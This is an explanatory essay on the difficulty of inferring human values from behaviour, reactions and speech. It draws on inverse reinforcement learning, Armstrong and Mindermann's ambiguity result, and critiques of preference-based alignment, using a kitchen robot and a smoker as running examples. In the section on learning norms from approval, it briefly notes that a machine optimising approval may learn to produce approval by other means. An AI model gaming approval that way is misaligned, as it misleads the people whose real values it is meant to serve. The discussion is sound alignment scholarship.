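Someone who leaves a mug dirty to save water may be thinking of people who live elsewhere or aren't born yet. The robot's sensors can miss this concern because they record reactions to the kitchen, which doesn't change when a distant reservoir runs low.

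Because people react to things they only imagine, the robot could describe a drought and measure how much they sweat, but it would be measuring their reaction to the description. In 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people who read about one named hungry girl gave more than twice as much money as people who read statistics about millions of hungry people. Presumably few of the donors would say, on reflection, that one child matters more than millions.

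Past behaviour can sometimes predict choices that people have never faced. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists studied a possible cut in Denmark's tax on new cars, long one of the highest in the world. The economists estimated people's preferences from how they owned and traded cars under the high tax, then calculated what they would do under lower ones. This is reasonable because buying a cheaper car is a familiar choice at a new price. The same reasoning does not justify using someone's breakfast choices to predict what they would want in a kitchen fire, because a fire presents different kinds of choices.

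### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Even when a signal concerns something the person values, it has more than one explanation. Someone who passes over the dirty mug may care about water and believe that washing up wastes it, or may not care about water and believe that the mug belongs to a guest. These two explanations predict different behaviour once the guest goes home. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this kind of ambiguity, examining what an agent might do in new conditions when its behaviour only partly reveals its beliefs about the world.

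Rewards are ambiguous even if the robot knows what the person believes and assumes they choose well. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a standard result about its limits, which is that behaviour cannot distinguish a reward function $r$ from

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

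Here $s$ is the present state, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the weight given to future rewards. $\Phi$ can be any function that assigns a bounded number to each state. Suppose a person gets 10 points for making tea. Let $\Phi$ be 4 when the kettle is full and 0 otherwise, and let $\gamma$ be 1. The new reward function gives 4 points for filling the kettle and 6 for pouring the tea, which still adds up to 10. Both functions explain why the person fills the kettle, but they have different implications for whether the person would like the robot to fill it for them.

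The robot could settle this by offering. More generally, if people choose well, watching them in enough different circumstances removes most of the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe another kind of ambiguity that no amount of watching will remove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

### The person who always errs

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into actions. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. The robot sees only the actions, and has to work out both parts. Here are three accounts of someone who takes the mug:

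| | Reward for the mug | Reward for the glass | How the person chooses | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | +1 | −1 | Takes the option with the higher reward | Mug |
| Always errs | −1 | +1 | Takes the option with the lower reward | Mug |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes the mug by reflex | Mug |

More observation doesn't show which account is right. If the person takes the glass for cold drinks, we can make each account fit by changing the rewards or the reflex for cold drinks. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and the accounts still fit equally well.

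Occam's razor, the usual way to choose between theories that fit the same facts, favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the account. The program for the first row of the table contains an instruction to pick the highest number and a list of two numbers. The program for the second row contains an instruction to pick the lowest number and the same list with the signs swapped, so it is equally long. For a realistic person with a complicated planner, reversing both parts takes two minus signs, which add almost nothing to the program's length.

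If a helpful robot always brings the mug and the person always errs, the person gets −1 instead of +1, a loss of 2 points. Always bringing the glass risks the same loss with a rational person. Tossing a coin loses 1 point on average in both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general result that, without assumptions about the planner, no strategy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible loss.

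They also argue that sensible accounts of a person are likely to be longer than silly ones. The indifferent account needs only a description of what the person does, whereas a sensible one must also include which of those actions are mistakes. For example, people will pay more for chocolates if they have just been thinking about a high number, or if the chocolates taste better. Most of us would call only the first effect a bias, but we couldn't tell that from the purchases alone.

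Armstrong and Mindermann prove that silly accounts are close to the shortest possible, but they only conjecture that sensible ones are not, which makes this part of the argument weaker. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain their goals, because goals often shorten a description. For example, "wants the mug" is much shorter than a list of the things someone might do to get it, such as walking around a chair, opening a cupboard or asking a friend to pass it.

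This objection does not rule out the person who always errs. Saying that someone wants the opposite of what they get, and reliably fails to get it, is as simple as saying that they want what they get. The robot has to choose between these explanations because it is supposed to help people get what they want. If it only had to predict what people do, it could ignore the difference, much as a physicist can ignore the difference between two theories that predict the same events.

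### Ordinary assumptions about people

Nobody believes in the person who always errs. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and infer that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour that people didn't learn from observation alone. Examples might be that adults usually succeed at easy tasks, or that people make fewer mistakes when they aren't rushed. A natural reply to the argument is that a designer can solve the problem by building such assumptions into the robot.

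This often works. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned what travellers want from 110 million Google Maps trips, balancing traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more principled assumption, *resource rationality*, which holds that many apparent errors come from using limited time and attention sensibly. A robot that assumed this would give more weight to choices people had thought about for longer. It would also reject the idea that a person always errs, because avoiding the best option every time requires working out what it is, which saves no effort.

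How much the robot can learn depends on what it assumes about the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a learner whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero with practice. From this assumption alone, an observer can in general infer only the preferred action in each situation. If the person's favourite mug breaks, the robot cannot tell which one they would like second best. Hong and colleagues prove a more encouraging result, which limits how far a slightly wrong model of the person can mislead the robot. But their proof assumes that a correct model would identify a single reward function, which Armstrong and Mindermann dispute.

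The reply works for driving because people agree on what a driver's mistakes are. Nobody thinks a driver stuck in traffic values being there. When people disagree about what counts as a mistake, they are often disagreeing about values, and the designer has to take a side. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

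*Human irrationality* describes a simulated short-sighted person who can look only four steps ahead, and so walks to a nearby reward without noticing one farther away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one. The researchers know the simulated person's true rewards because they chose them, but with a real person, somebody has to decide whether that person is short-sighted or just cares more about the present.

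### A smoker, a patient and a quiet household

A smoker looks at a packet of cigarettes on the counter and reaches for it, and their pulse rises. A robot correctly infers that they want a cigarette. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about two-thirds of American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit. If those who want to quit crave cigarettes as much as those who don't, then by Bayes' rule the craving doesn't change the probability that this person wants to quit, which stays at about two-thirds.

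A craving may not even show that the person will enjoy the cigarette. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes *wanting*, the pull that a reward or a reminder of it exerts, from *liking*, the pleasure of getting it. In 1989, he and his colleagues studied rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine and no longer fed themselves. When the researchers put sugar water in their mouths, the rats still licked their lips as healthy rats do. Two years later, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein reported the opposite pattern when they electrically stimulated rats' brains. The rats ate more but did not lick their lips more. Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since 1993 that addictive drugs can increase wanting while liking stays the same or falls.

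A robot that measured both wanting and liking would know more than one that measured only craving. But the wish to quit is separate from both, since a smoker can crave a cigarette, enjoy it and still wish they didn't smoke. A robot that treated every craving as a mistake would be wrong about the third of smokers who have no wish to quit. Better evidence comes from outside the moment of craving, such as nicotine patches in the bathroom or a request last week to hide the lighter.

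The patient, by contrast, wants to avoid something they value. After several rounds of chemotherapy, some people feel sick as soon as they arrive at the hospital, before receiving any drug. A robot bringing the drip would record sweating, a fast pulse and a face turned away. Suppose 5% of the patients who come for treatment have privately changed their minds about continuing. If 90% of them show distress, as do 60% of those who still want to continue, observing distress raises the probability that a patient has changed their mind only from 5% to about 7%.

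Distress is still a good reason to slow down, offer something for the nausea and ask whether the patient wants to continue. The robot should stop if the patient tells it to, but it shouldn't cancel the treatment because of their pulse.

Sometimes there is no distress to detect. In one household, the daughter clears the table every evening while her brothers sit and talk. Everyone's pulse is steady, and nobody scowls when the robot hands her the plates. A robot that learned from these reactions would go on handing her the plates. She may think the arrangement is right, may never have considered it, or may have given up objecting. Her brothers may be comfortable only because the arrangement suits them.

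Asking people directly might not reveal what they value either. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a terrible famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, who belonged to one of the most deprived groups in the country. Sen thought the widows reported so little illness because they had learned to expect little.

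### A perfect brain reader

These problems may arise only because the robot has to observe people from the outside. Suppose it could read every process in a person's brain at every moment without error.

Following a person's reasoning would remove some of the ambiguity about what they value. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. Her cards beat nearly anything he could hold, but he is playing as if his were better. She calls. She may want the money and think, from her cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that she will lose. The two goals are opposites, but combined with different beliefs they lead to the same action. Someone who could follow Alice's reasoning would see what odds she calculated and whether she was hoping to win.

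They add that this works only if the observer knows what each part of the process means, but a brain has no labels. It may not even have a part that stores values, because "value" may be a description that people apply to the workings of the whole brain.

Suppose the reader also had the right labels, and found both a craving for a cigarette and a wish to be free of it. We would still have to decide which of these reflects what the smoker values. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested in 1971 that it depends on which desire the person wants to act on. This fits the smoker well, but someone with anorexia may wish they had no appetite, and most people would side with the appetite. We can apply Frankfurt's rule to a brain scan, but the scan can't show whether the rule is right.

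A complete record of a person's experience doesn't settle what they should want. In a trial published in 2003, Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman studied 682 colonoscopy patients. For about half of them, the doctor left the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which added discomfort but was less painful than what came before. These patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the other patients did. Even if a brain reader could measure each moment of pain and the later memory perfectly, those measurements wouldn't determine which of them matters when a patient asks for the better procedure.

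Someone who has never thought about an issue has no considered view for the reader to find. The reader could simulate the person thinking it over, but it would have to choose which facts and arguments to present, and in what order. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions changes how people assess their own values. And if the reader found from the brothers' brains that they sincerely endorsed the arrangement at dinner, it would know what they valued but not whether the arrangement was fair. Gabriel therefore distinguishes what people believe about value from what is valuable.

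### Approval and shared emotion as starting points

Some researchers in machine ethics propose that machines learn norms as children do, from approval and disapproval. When people react to something the machine does, it treats the difference between its action and what they would have liked as an error to reduce. These researchers argue that nobody can write down a complete list of norms, and that much of human morality consists of quick emotional judgments that people justify afterwards. If they are right, a look of disapproval reveals more about a person's values than the argument above suggests.

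The proposal is strongest for norms that people leave unstated. A person who asks a robot for tea won't mention the nearby laptop, but will gasp when the robot carries the mug over it. People the robot isn't serving can also show disapproval, so the robot may learn something from a guest's raised eyebrows that it would never learn from its owner's face.

But a robot can't read the reactions of people who aren't present. The robot at the family dinner would get approval for handing the plates to the daughter and disapproval for handing them to a brother. Supporters of this approach acknowledge that a machine that conforms in this way can help keep bad customs going. People also feel disapproval that they don't endorse, as when someone flinches at a visitor's accent and is ashamed of flinching. And a machine that optimises approval may learn to produce it by other means, as in the wobbling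 mug example.

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) suggest that human values combine values shared with other mammals, human powers of thought, and thousands of years of social and cultural change. They draw on work in neuroscience by Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems that mammals share, including fear, care, grief and play. A machine that started with these could refine its model of what people value by observing them, and should need fewer examples than one that started without them.

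Sarma and Hay illustrate the danger with a domestic robot that notices the nutritional value of the family pet and cooks it. A robot that assumed from the start that mammals become attached to their companions would be much less likely to make this mistake. They add that the line between pets and food can be blurred on a farm, so the robot can't rely on attachment alone to decide which animals it may cook.

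Shared emotion also supplies the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is missing. If the robot assumes that a mammal that cries out when burned is better off not being burned, it can reject the explanation that the person wants to be burned but always fails to make it happen. This assumption is hard to dispute and covers a lot of what matters to people. But some values, such as saving water for strangers or keeping a promise to someone who has died, depend heavily on thought and culture. Sarma and Hay claim only that mammalian values are a good place to start, not that they are the whole of human values.

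### Whether preferences are the right target

The argument so far has assumed that a robot should infer and serve people's values, but most systems infer preferences instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to this even when the inference succeeds, because preferences leave out people's reasons. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other where possible, and then acts. Someone choosing between the mug and the glass might consider comfort, water and what the guest will need. The robot sees only the action, so it can't tell how the person would rank a paper cup.

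A reward function that depends only on the present state can't express the wish to keep a promise. The kitchen looks the same whether or not anyone promised to leave the last slice of cake. A designer can add the promise to the state, but only after realising that promises matter.

People may be unable to weigh some values against each other. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the habit of forcing people to choose between options they can't compare, and suggests that people may make these choices by mentally weighting each value. Suppose someone can spend an hour visiting a lonely neighbour or practising the piano. The visit scores 1 for friendship and 0 for music, and practice scores the reverse. If the weight they put on friendship varies at random between 0 and 1 from day to day, they will choose each option half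 the time, and a robot will conclude that they are indifferent rather than unable to compare the two.

The robot can test this by making one option slightly better. If the visit now scores 1.1 for friendship, an indifferent person should choose it nearly every time. The person with competing values will choose it on only 52% of days, when 1.1 times the weight on friendship exceeds the weight on music. If a robot assumed this person had no real preference and pushed the slightly better option, it would be ignoring a conflict they care about.

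Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected have agreed on. A kitchen robot would aim to be a good kitchen helper and use people's preferences as evidence of how to help. They accept that learning a reward function is adequate for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale, such as buying groceries. On this view, a robot that only fetches drinks can do well without knowing what anyone values, but this becomes harder as it takes over running the household.

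Later work has mostly extended this criticism. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a dataset records preferences at one point in time, so a system trained on it keeps serving those preferences even as people and norms change. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers and defines alignment as a continuing process between people and machines, which implies that no single round of inference could complete it.

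In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) keep preferences as the source of information. They test whether people can be led to express their preferences in the way the model assumes, instead of fitting the model more closely to people. This could make answers to a robot's questions easier to interpret, but it doesn't help with physiological signals such as pulse and sweating, which people can't learn to produce according to a model.

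A robot that follows standards for its role still needs to understand the individual. The standard "help people to be healthy" might lead it to hide cigarettes from a smoker who has thought about the risks and accepts them. If the standard is "respect what people have decided", the robot still has to find out what this person has decided.

### What language adds

Part of the argument does not apply to language, because people can talk about things that aren't in the room and give reasons for what they want. Sarma and Hay describe two friends choosing a restaurant. One wants Indian food and the other wants Italian. A robot that tracked their gaze along the street would record a conflict. If it asked them why, it might learn that one wants something spicy and the other wants noodles, and suggest a Thai restaurant that neither had looked at.

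The problem of the person who always errs also applies to language. Speaking is a kind of behaviour, so a planner that gets everything backwards could also make someone who hates the mug say "I'd love the mug". To rule this out, the robot has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody can interpret a speaker without such an assumption. It is much safer than assuming that people pursue what they value, which fails for many smokers. It can still fail when people are polite, resigned or mistaken about their own reasons.

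Written language may also supply many of the normative assumptions that a designer would otherwise have to list. People often write sentences like "I shouldn't have had that third drink", which label an action as a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models may have learned roughly how people use words such as "helpful" and "honest", though they doubt that language models alone are good models of people. A robot with such a model would classify a cigarette after a promise to quit as a likely lapse. But this classification would be based on what people in general write, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that judgments about rational behaviour differ between cultures and individuals.

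In a conversation, the robot can also ask about a conflict. Suppose the smoker says at breakfast, "Don't give me a cigarette tonight, even if I ask", then asks for one at eleven that night. The request could be the lapse they predicted or a real change of mind, and their craving would look the same either way. The robot can remind them of what they said and ask whether anything has changed. "No, I just want one" suggests a lapse. "Yes, I've decided to quit after the holidays" suggests a change of mind, but someone with a strong craving might also say that to get the cigarette.
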